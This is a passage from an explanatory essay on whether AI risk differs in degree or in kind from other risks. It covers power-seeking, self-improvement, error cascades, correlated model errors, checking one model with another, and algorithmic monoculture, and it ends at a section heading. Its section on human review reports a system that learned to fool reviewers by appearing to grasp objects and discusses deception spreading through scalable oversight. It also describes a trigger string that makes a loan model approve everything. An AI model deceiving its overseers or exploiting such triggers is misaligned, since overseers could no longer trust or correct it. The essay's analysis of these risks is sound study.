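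This would not reassure Bengio or Carlsmith much. Bengio thinks it is hard to ensure that AI systems understand people's intentions and values, and that a system that understood them might still not act on them. Carlsmith expects advanced systems to understand what people want, but worries that they might not care. A system that didn't care could give the same answer as GPT-4o. Thorstad has a stronger argument when he says that many examples of wrongly learned goals come from very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. Evidence from more capable agents, including those in the 2026 incidents, therefore matters a great deal to this step in the argument.

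### Narrow or incoherent goals

Other critics doubt that AI systems would have the kind of goals the argument depends on. Eric Drexler, whose work Bales and colleagues discuss, argues that people can and should build advanced AI without giving it such goals. A system's goals might also be short-term. A system whose only goal is to finish a task this afternoon has little use for money next year.

Carlsmith replies that developers will probably build systems that plan toward goals because such systems are very useful, and that training a system to do complicated work might produce goals even if nobody intends it. Companies want agents that can carry out long projects with little help, and a long project gives a system more reason to gather resources and keep running.

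Some proponents argue that a capable system couldn't have incoherent goals for long. If it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, someone could charge it a small fee for each swap until it was back where it started with less money. They say an advanced system would avoid this by acting as if it were maximising one consistent measure of value. Bales and colleagues report that philosophers have found that the connection between avoiding exploitation and maximising anything is less straightforward than this argument suggests.

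The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent would do if we knew nothing about what it wanted. Bales and colleagues describe his results as mixed, since some of the supposedly common steps hold up and others do not. They also note that he assumes the agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, whereas human intentions and training will shape the goals of real systems. They advise both sides to pay more attention to the goals that future systems are likely to have, which is good advice because training could give a system scruples as well as ambitions.

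Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that any system intelligent enough to threaten humanity could also reflect on its goals, and so might give up absurd or immoral ones. Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting in this way. They consider it unsettled whether AI systems will seek power. Kraus (2025) takes a similar view of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

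### Whether self-improvement would keep going

The claim that AI could rapidly improve itself requires a separate argument. The philosopher David Chalmers bases his on the proportionality thesis that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Bales and colleagues write this as C = a × I, where C is design ability, I is intelligence and a is a positive constant.

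Suppose that each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more capable than itself. After ten generations, capability is about 2.6 times its starting level, and it keeps growing. If instead each gain is half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total improvement never passes about 21%. Chalmers acknowledges that returns might diminish in a way like this, and nobody has shown which pattern is correct.

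The equation itself may also be flawed, because it multiplies intelligence by a constant, which makes sense only if intelligence comes in amounts, as length does. If we can say only that one system is more intelligent than another, and not how many times more, then nobody can state the thesis. The legal scholar Peter Salib raises a different objection, that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it couldn't be sure of controlling its successor's goals. But human developers could still improve it.

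The power-seeking argument does not depend on runaway self-improvement. Carlsmith emphasizes self-improvement much less than some earlier writers did, and his six claims require only that AI systems become very capable by some route.

### Whether irreversibility is new

Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens could also do harm that nobody would get a chance to learn from, so irreversibility alone doesn't make AI a new kind of risk. Someone who holds the Degree view could accept everything Carlsmith says about the stakes and still treat AI as one more dangerous technology to control with secure facilities, licences and treaties.

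Bengio replies that the danger of a technology depends on its power, its autonomy and how many people can get hold of it. Nuclear material is hard to obtain and few people can operate the weapons, but anyone can download some AI models or give them instructions in ordinary language. Easy access is a difference of degree, however, and Bengio says that synthetic biology is also becoming more accessible. Autonomy is a better candidate for a difference in kind, because a nuclear warhead doesn't try to launch itself. Whether an AI system would do anything comparable again depends on whether it would seek power.

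Irreversibility affects which precautions make sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recommends asking in advance what could go wrong instead of waiting to see. Such precautions have a mixed record even with materials that have no goals. Carlsmith finds the safety history of nuclear facilities and the highest-security biological laboratories far from comforting.

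### What the view implies for human review

If the Kind view is right, human review is useful only while the reviewer can judge the output and the system isn't acting to defeat that judgement. Both conditions hold in the benefit office, because the official can read the file and see that the claimant has moved house, and the program doesn't plan how to get its recommendation accepted.

A more capable system could produce work that the reviewer can't judge. If it rewrites 200,000 lines of the software that controls a power grid, an engineer can still reject the new version but may have no good way to decide whether she should. She could read the system's summary of the changes, but then she would be trusting the system she was supposed to check.

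A system can also learn to produce work that merely looks right. Carlsmith describes one that was trained on a grasping task using human feedback. It learned to place its hand so that it seemed to the reviewer to be holding the object when it wasn't. Training rewarded the reviewer's approval, so the system could learn this without any wish to deceive. A system that understood its situation could do it on purpose. Measures against automation bias, such as hiding a risk score, would help the reviewer stay alert but wouldn't reveal what the system had concealed.

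Limiting the system to advice wouldn't remove the difficulty, since someone would still have to judge the advice. Other AI systems might help. Cappelen and colleagues describe a method called scalable oversight, in which people use an AI system they already trust to test a more capable one, then use that one to test the next. They consider whether it works an open question that depends on experiments. A mistake early in the chain could spread, because a system that passed its test by deception would then help test later ones.

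## The view that enough speed and scale changes the kind of risk

People who hold the Threshold view agree with the Degree view that speed and scale make ordinary errors more harmful. They also agree with the Kind view that AI could create a new danger, but they don't think this requires a system with goals of its own. They think ordinary programs doing routine work could create such a danger if they became so fast or widespread that people could no longer correct their mistakes.

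### Speed, scale, scope and sophistication

In *Where AI Provides Value*, a June 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe four advantages that AI can have over people. Speed is how quickly a system does a task, and scale is the number of places where it can do the task at once. Scope is the range of tasks it can do, as when one chatbot writes poems, essays and computer code. Sophistication is the number of factors it can consider at once. An AI system with one of these advantages may replace a person even if it does the job worse.

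Speed can also change the task itself. Schneier and Sanders call high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, a fundamentally different kind of trading, with its own strategies and risks. A program can profit from a price difference that disappears before a person could notice it. Other programs can then react to its orders before anyone understands what is happening, as they did in the crash of 2010.

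Schneier gave more examples in a 2024 talk, *How AI Will Change Democracy*, published on Schneier on Security. Suing someone is expensive, so filing a lawsuit shows that a person is serious. If AI made lawsuits free, filing one would no longer show this, and courts might receive far more cases than they could hear. Nearly everyone breaks traffic laws occasionally and gets away with it. Cameras that caught every offence would change how people drive, even if the law stayed the same.

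In both examples, cost or a shortage of staff limited something, and people had come to rely on that limit without planning to. This is a good reason to expect surprises when AI removes such limits. It is much weaker evidence of catastrophe, since some of the changes Schneier describes would be welcome, such as cheap legal help for people who can't afford a lawyer.

### "More Is Different"

The physicist Philip Anderson made a more general argument in his 1972 article "More Is Different". According to *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), he argued that more complex systems can have new properties that nobody could predict even from precise knowledge of their parts. Freezing is an everyday example of a property that depends on the number of molecules, since a single water molecule can't freeze.

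Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, applies the idea to AI in his blog series *More Is Different for AI*. He argues that machine-learning systems have changed qualitatively as they have grown, so people should expect more such changes. Some important failures may not exist in any current system, and they might appear too quickly for developers to wait for them before acting. He therefore thinks thought experiments about future systems deserve attention alongside comparisons with current systems and with people.

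Steinhardt still thinks that experimental findings generalise surprisingly far, and that well-chosen experiments on today's systems can reveal a lot about later ones. His argument from past qualitative changes supports expecting new behaviour, but showing that the next change will be dangerous also requires a mechanism that connects growth to harm.

### How one error can cause many others

Suppose a supermarket's ordering program misreads a delivery note and orders far too much milk. A pricing program cuts the price to clear the surplus. A forecasting program then wrongly records the extra sales as higher demand, and the ordering program buys more milk. Kasirzadeh calls this a feedback loop, because the original disturbance travels around a network and grows with each pass. She also describes error cascades, in which one AI system produces a flawed output and other systems build on it.

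A simple model shows when such a chain stays small. Let R be the average number of further wrong actions that each wrong action triggers. One error triggers R more on average, those trigger R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first error, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total rises slowly at first and then very steeply. The last column of the table shows what happens if a reviewer stops half of the follow-on errors before they take effect, which halves R.

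| R without review | Average total from one error | Average total if a reviewer stops half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | No finite limit | 4 |
| 2 | No finite limit | No finite limit |

At R = 0.9, the average total of wrong actions stays below 10 however long the chain runs. At R = 1.1, one error leads on average to about 1,280 wrong actions within fifty rounds, and the total keeps growing after that. A nuclear chain reaction follows the same arithmetic. In a small lump of uranium, each splitting atom causes fewer than one other to split on average, so the reaction dies out, while in a large enough lump it sustains itself.

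Greater speed can push R past 1 even if the programs are as accurate as before. Suppose a wrong action triggers another every ten hours on average until someone corrects it, and staff take five hours to do so. Each wrong action then triggers an average of 0.5 others, so R is 0.5. If the programs run three times as fast and the staff take as long as before, R rises to 1.5. If the staff also work three times as fast, R stays at 0.5, because it depends on how fast errors spread compared with how fast people correct them.

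In a tightly coupled system, each step triggers the next before anyone can intervene, which raises R. The sociologist Charles Perrow made tight coupling a central idea in the study of industrial accidents. The milk orders are tightly coupled if the programs send them straight to the supplier. If large orders wait overnight for a buyer's approval, the buyer can cancel the bad ones, and other staff have time to notice the overflowing fridges.

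The buyer doesn't have to catch every follow-on error to end the chain. At R = 1.5, catching half of them reduces an unlimited chain to an average of four wrong actions. The share she must catch rises with R, to more than half if R is 2 and more than nine in ten if R is 10.

The model treats every wrong action as equally harmful and assumes that R stays constant. In practice, R might fall because the supermarket runs out of money or the supplier runs out of milk, so "no finite limit" is true only of the formula. R might also rise if there are too many errors for staff to correct. An average also hides how much chains vary, since most may stop almost immediately while a few become enormous. The model follows one initial error, but a fault shared by many copies of a program could start many chains at once. It also assumes that no system is trying to avoid correction, which is the possibility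 that most concerns people who hold the Kind view.

The largest practical difficulty is measuring R. If R rose from 0.9 to 1.1, most errors would still die out quickly, so the owner of a network of programs might not know about the rise, and a good safety record would give little warning.

### Catastrophe without a catastrophic decision

Kasirzadeh applies similar reasoning to whole societies. She calls the usual picture of a sudden AI takeover the decisive hypothesis. In her own account, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up until a modest shock causes collapse.

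The two hypotheses differ in where the harm starts, how it spreads and how quickly it develops. In the decisive hypothesis, one system reaches nearly everything and gains more power at each step. In the accumulative hypothesis, many systems cause local damage that spreads through particular connections, and society gradually loses its ability to recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made people distrust almost everything they see, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have given criminals many new ways into computer networks. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

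She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the chance to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can spread. The pandemic supports her claim about how far a shock would travel, but the world recovered, so it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent. Her scenario also relies on a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it doesn't clearly show that a modest shock would be enough.

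*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a slower version of the argument that doesn't require a sudden shock. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems could do all this work better or more cheaply, people would lose much of the influence that comes from being needed.

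Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies to one that lives on oil revenue. It depends less on taxing its citizens, so even if they kept their votes, politicians might have less reason to educate them, consult them or protect their freedoms. Even an authoritarian ruler currently needs human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. An automated security force might remove that limit too.

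Competition would drive the change. A company that kept careful human oversight could lose business to one that handed more decisions to AI, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the obvious remedies could move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but their income would come from a government that no longer relied on them.

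Each AI system could do what its owner asked throughout this process. A bank could have good reasons to approve its new loan software, and a ministry its new tax software, after reviewers had correctly found no errors. Reviewing outputs one at a time would not prevent the loss of influence, because no single output would cause it. Chin similarly concludes that much of the protection would have to come later in the process, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

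The early signs might also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified economic model in which wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. This is a good example of what the Threshold view predicts, but it comes from the model's assumptions, not observed wages.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both these accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out social feedback that would slow it down. People organise, strike, vote, pass laws and refuse to use technologies they dislike. He finds it implausible that society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

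In terms of the chain-of-errors model, Jedlička is saying that resistance would reduce R as the damage became visible. He is right that neither account gives resistance enough weight, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss it, arguing that strikes and protests would become less effective as companies and governments needed people less. People who object while employers still need them therefore have far more power than those who wait. Jedlička doesn't promise a safe outcome, because he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause major social conflict before such AI exists.

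### Whether the jumps are real

The Threshold view is more worrying if changes arrive suddenly. Much of the evidence for sudden change in AI came from emergent abilities. According to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, Wei and colleagues popularised the term for language models in 2022 and cited Anderson's article. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not. On some tasks, small models scored no better than chance, but scores rose sharply above a certain model size.

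Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. For example, a model might have to produce a five-digit sum and get credit only if every digit is correct. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. So as the model steadily gets better at producing digits, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

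They tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family of models. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the apparent jump in arithmetic became a smooth improvement. More test questions showed that even the small models performed above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gave the correct option the highest probability. They also made image-processing systems appear to have emergent abilities by choosing suitable scoring methods.

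Later researchers found thresholds that this explanation doesn't account for. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared each model's test scores with its training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. On eight of twelve sets of test questions, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, which covered exams and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

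Du and colleagues then rescored the two sets of exam questions using the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which can change by any amount. The threshold remained, but performance climbed gradually once the loss had dropped below about 2.2. Gradual improvement past a threshold is weaker evidence of danger than a sudden leap to high performance would be.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the way models are scored explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions inside models during training, but they still don't know which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in how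 a model works.

An all-or-nothing score is sometimes the right way to judge risk. Suppose breaking into a company's network takes twenty steps, and one mistake ruins the attempt. If the steps are independent, an attacker who gets each one right 90% of the time succeeds in about 12% of attempts, and one who gets each right 99% of the time succeeds in about 82%. The attacker's skill may have improved smoothly, but the company goes from fairly safe to very unsafe. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related argument that researchers have to ask what a score means for mastery of the task, as well as whether the score is continuous.

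Schaeffer and colleagues' finding could still help prevent such a break-in. Developers who measured success on each step could see the danger growing before the first complete attack succeeded, which would give them time to prepare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for measures of this sort, including measures of a model's internal workings that change before its visible behaviour does.

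### Whether "kind" only means "a lot"

Someone who holds the Degree view could accept all these examples and still deny that any of them is a difference in kind. Carlini treats cheap, personalised phishing as an old crime that now costs less to commit. Schneier says that cheap litigation would change the meaning of a lawsuit. In both cases AI removes a cost that had kept the activity rare, so the two writers may disagree more about what to call the change than about the facts. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses a similar question about whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer-grained metric shows it growing smoothly.

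Calling a risk different in kind is useful if it means that a precaution has stopped working. When R is below 1, halving the number of initial errors halves the expected harm, so making programs more accurate is a good defence. When R is above 1, a single remaining error can start a chain that keeps growing, so the owner needs a way to stop it. High-frequency trading also differs in kind by this test, because a person can approve each order at human speed but not when a program sends thousands a second. Gradual disempowerment would too, because checking each system's work would no longer protect people's influence.

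Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that circuit breakers and limited access are ordinary engineering, and that they already recommend both. So the Threshold view is compatible with most of their policies. But it gives a reason to doubt that a good record with small systems justifies the same precautions for much faster or more widespread ones. The Threshold view also describes a lesser danger than the one Carlsmith fears, because a chain of ordinary errors doesn't resist attempts to stop it.

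Anyone who claims that AI is approaching a threshold should therefore say what is increasing and which precaution will fail. Schneier does both in his lawsuit example, where the number of cases could exceed what the courts can hear. His claim that millions of AI-controlled accounts could change the nature of propaganda is harder to assess, because he doesn't say how many accounts would be enough or which defence they would defeat.

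## How machine errors add up

A machine's mistake can do harm without causing other mistakes. When a program wrongly rejects a benefit claim, the harm may be limited to one household that can't pay its rent. The total harm from such mistakes depends on how many the program makes before someone stops it, and on whether they are spread out over time or happen all at once.

### Damage before anyone stops the program

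A simple formula gives the size of the damage:

damage before stopping = decisions per day × error rate × harm per error × detection delay in days

A clerk who decides 50 claims a day and gets 2% of them wrong will make 5 errors in five working days (50 × 0.02 × 5) if nobody corrects her. A program that decides 50,000 claims a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong will make 1,250 errors in the same period if nobody corrects it. If each error costs a claimant £200, the clerk's errors cost £1,000 and the program's cost £250,000. The program's error rate is a quarter of the clerk's, but it does 250 times as much damage because it decides 1,000 times as many claims.

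But the program has also decided 250,000 claims. Clerks with a 2% error rate would make 5,000 errors on the same claims, spread over far more time or people. One clerk would need about twenty years to decide them all, and a thousand clerks would need five days. Anyone waiting for a decision should prefer the program, because its chance of giving them a wrong answer is 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 50.

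Counting errors per claim is more useful when people would have done the work anyway, as in an office with 250,000 claims to decide. Counting errors per day makes more sense when a program takes on work that nobody would have paid a clerk to do, such as checking every claimant's bank records every night. Without the program, nobody would make those decisions, so all of its errors are additional.

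How long a fault goes undetected depends partly on how visible its errors are. Suppose one wronged claimant in a hundred complains, so that the first complaint comes after about a hundred errors. The clerk takes 100 working days to make that many and the program takes less than half a day, so the office learns of the program's fault much sooner. But the early complaint is of little use if the office investigates slowly. During a five-day investigation, the clerk makes five more errors and the program makes 1,250 more.

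The losses of a few dollars that Carlini worries about would take much longer to discover. If only one victim in 100,000 complained, this program would run for about 400 working days before the first complaint.

### Why it matters whether errors come together

The formula assumes that ten errors do ten times as much harm as one. This is reasonable when a program wrongly refuses unrelated claims, but not when the same few people have to correct all the errors. Two programs with the same average number of errors can then do very different amounts of harm if one makes its errors steadily and the other makes most of them on a few days.

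Statisticians describe this difference with a correlation, r. If r is 0, the errors are independent, so knowing that one decision is wrong gives no clue about the others. If r is 1, the decisions are either all right or all wrong. For N decisions, each with probability p of being wrong, the variance of the number of errors is:

N p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Each decision contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and correlation adds r × p(1 − p) for every decision paired with every other. There are nearly N² such pairings, so in a large system even a small correlation matters a great deal. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically falls from its average. With 10,000 decisions a day and a 1% error rate, the average is 100 errors whatever the correlation:

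| Correlation between errors (r) | Average errors per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | about 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 100 |
| 0.05 | 100 | about 223 |
| 1 | 100 | about 995 |

At r = 1, the program makes no errors on 99 days out of 100 and gets all 10,000 decisions wrong on the other. Even at a correlation of roughly 0.05, a program that averages 100 errors a day can make about 78 on 99 days out of 100 and about 2,300 on the other.

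Suppose this program directs patients to hospital departments, and staff can find and move up to 1,000 misdirected patients a day. If its errors were independent, it would almost never misdirect more than 140 patients in a day, and staff would always be able to move them all. Because the errors are correlated, staff can move every misdirected patient on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day about 1,300 patients stay in the wrong department.

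If every error does the same amount of harm, correlation between errors does not change the average harm. It matters when people can repair only a limited amount of damage, as is usually the case in a disaster. Ordinary errors can then exceed that limit even if their average number stays the same, which supports part of the Threshold view. To cause a catastrophe, though, the same fault would also have to affect a huge number of individually dangerous decisions before anyone could intervene.

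Correlation also makes a program hard to test. Someone who watched the hospital program for thirty days would have about a 74% chance of seeing only good days. If that happened, they would conclude that it was more accurate than a program with independent errors. An insurer prefers a million policies to a hundred because independent losses even out, but correlated errors don't fully even out however many decisions a program makes. At a correlation of 0.05 and an error rate of 1%, the standard deviation of the number of errors stays above twice the average number.

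### How often different models make the same mistake

One way to make errors less correlated is to use models from different companies, but this works only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice exam questions. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions that each had three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

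Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models can also appear to share an error because the answer key is faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. For six of them, the key was wrong or the question had more than one correct answer. Such cases were rare, so they can't explain most of the overlap, but they are a reason not to treat every shared "error" as a shared misunderstanding.

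In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the correlation between models' errors in judging which of two answers was better. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five small models two sets of instructions, and the average correlation was 0.21. The bracket in the variance formula is then 1 + 9 × 0.21, or about 2.9, so the ten votes carry roughly as much information as 10 ÷ 2.9, or 3.5, independent ones.

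The strongest models' errors overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three rival companies, each judged 91% to 93% of the pairs correctly. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same calculation, their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes.

A possible explanation is that good models have stopped making the careless mistakes that used to distinguish them, and now fail only on questions that are hard for everyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how hard the weaker models found each pair. On their main test, the correlation between strong models hardly changed. But what is hard for weak models may not be what is hard for strong ones, and the cause remains unknown.

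### Using one model to check another

Suppose a model gets 8% of its answers wrong and a second model, equally accurate, checks them. The checker approves a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. If the two models' errors are independent, the checker misses 8% of the first model's errors, and fewer than one answer in 150 is both wrong and approved. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, the checker misses about 60% of them, and nearly one answer in 20 is both wrong and approved. The check is still worth having, but it provides much less protection than one would expect from a checker that is 92% accurate.

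Kim and colleagues found this problem when they used models to grade other models. The grader marked an answer as correct if it would have given the same one, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions where its own answer was wrong. This complicates scalable oversight, the plan to have trusted AI systems test more capable ones.

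Asking the same model again catches even fewer errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested model judges on questions that were reworded but kept their meaning. Of the 2,014 errors, 60% came with high consistency across the rewordings, and in most of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) changed the order of the options instead. Depending on the model, between 12% and 27% of questions received the same wrong answer in every order.

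Agreement among many models is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy. The panel did no better than its best member, apart from a negligible gain on one of the tests.

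In *ClinEdge* (2026), all seven AI systems tested missed the less obvious of two fractures on a hip X-ray. Six of the seven recommended the same operation for a patient who needed treatment without surgery. A doctor who consulted a second system would probably have received the same bad advice. But the test used only 32 cases, chosen for their difficulty, and the systems' pass and fail results matched 74% of the time, only somewhat more than the 67% expected by chance.

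There is also good evidence that checks of this kind can work. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students independently write the same program, which decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many agents had made the same geometry mistake, using a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

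Ron and colleagues then grouped the programs in threes and let each group decide by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed on 10,469 cases, and the worst group failed on 419. Voting was very good at removing mistakes that only one program made, but it could not remove mistakes that two of the three shared, which correlation makes more common.

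*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between models can be a better check on reasoning than a model trained to grade each step. It also describes six problems where four models agreed on an answer that the key marked wrong. In two, the models were right but had written the answer in a different form. In the other four, they shared a misconception or a habit, such as giving an energy per mole when it should have been per gram. No method that looks for disagreement could have caught these four errors.

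Choosing a checker that differs from the model it checks may help more than choosing the most accurate one. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the writing of 38 models by measuring how much a compression program could shrink each pair's texts when it compressed them together. Pairs whose writing had less in common shared fewer errors on unrelated tests. The overlap in errors beyond chance was about half as large for the least similar pairs as for the most similar.

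The benefit has a drawback if the different model is a worse one. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six strong ones, the number of effective votes doubled, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the enlarged panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models from rival companies. A weaker model may be more useful for flagging cases for a person to review than for outvoting a better model.

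### Many institutions, one algorithm

Correlated errors can also come from separate organisations that buy the same software. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that employers who share an algorithm can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. When two firms rank applicants separately, one may notice a good candidate whom the other has missed, but if they use the same ranking, both will miss that candidate.

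Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) later studied real hiring in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using about four million applications to 156 employers that all used screening software from the company pymetrics. The software decided whether to recommend applicants based on how they played online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, which is more than chance would produce. In a simulation of people applying more widely, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

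This is partly because the company reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone for most of a year. Bommasani and colleagues also analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Those companies did not all rely on one vendor, and their rejections looked independent.

The study had no information about who would have done the jobs well, so ten rejections don't prove that the software made ten errors. But when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant, so no applicant was unsuitable everywhere by the software's own standards. Each employer would have seen only an ordinary rejection, which suggests that a pattern like this could go undetected for a very long time.

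Applicants might not get many more chances if firms use different language models than if they all use the same one. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates.

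Some people defend monoculture, or at least think its dangers are exaggerated. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, each firm could hire one person and applicants could choose between offers. Applicants who found jobs were happier with them when all the firms used one model, because those it rated highly tended to get several offers. Firms made the best hires when they used the newest models, which were more accurate than models picked at random but also made more similar errors.

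*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that many algorithms give better information than a single one, provided the single one is no more accurate. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from one mathematical model of hiring that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Both papers give reasons to doubt that variety is always worth a loss of accuracy. But overall welfare is a total across everyone, so it could be high even in a market that shuts some people out completely.

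### How human errors compare

People are less consistent than most software. A tired clerk may refuse a claim on Friday that she would have approved on Monday, and her colleague might approve it on either day. This inconsistency is unfair to whoever gets the bad decision, but it makes clerks less likely to all get the same kind of case wrong at once. It also gives an appeal to a different official some chance of a different result.

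Measurements suggest that people's errors overlap less than those of language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the sentence task, about twice as many as the nine models. However, this estimate treated the people as interchangeable, and the task may have favoured them by using their majority view as the right answer.

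People can still share errors. The students in the 1986 experiment worked separately, some of them at different universities, and their programs still failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) found in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* that dermatologists' mistakes partly predicted which cases AI systems would get wrong. A mistaken instruction from head office could also make thousands of clerks refuse the same kind of claim, and the variance formula applies to the clerks' errors as well as to a program's.

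The program's errors are easier to trace and correct than the clerks' once someone has found the fault. If the program logged its decisions, investigators can see what data it used in each case, while a clerk may not remember why she refused a claim last March. Investigators can also run the corrected program on all 250,000 old claims and list the people the faulty version wronged. To find the clerks' 5,000 errors, someone would have to reread the files, and would make new mistakes. The correction to the program also applies everywhere at once, whereas a thousand clerks would each need retraining.

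These advantages depend on the kind of program. Bommasani and colleagues could run old applicants through the hiring software again because it always gave the same output for the same input. *ClinEdge* reports that some of its medical systems gave different answers to the same case on different dates, which makes a fault harder to reproduce. A correction that reaches every copy at once can also introduce a new error into all of them.

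Criminals can exploit a repeatable fault. Carlini imagines a bank that uses a language model to review business loans. Someone then discovers a string of characters that makes the model approve any application containing it. A corrupt loan officer could approve only so many loans in a day, but the string would work every time, and a gang could use it to get thousands of loans worth a few million dollars each. The bank could reduce its losses by limiting how much the model may lend in a day, even if the bank didn't yet know about the fault.

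## Five cases in which computer outputs took effect without review

In August 2012, a software fault cost the American brokerage Knight Capital more than $460 million in under an hour. The firm had no automatic limit on its total trading. Investigators have also studied a stock market crash in 2010, a faulty security update in 2024, and two systems through which the governments of Michigan and Australia wrongly demanded money from people who had claimed benefits.

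None of these failures needed advanced AI, and most needed no AI at all. The programs followed fairly simple instructions that people had written. The cases are therefore good evidence about what happens when outputs take effect unchecked, but they can't show whether a more capable system would pursue goals of its own.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

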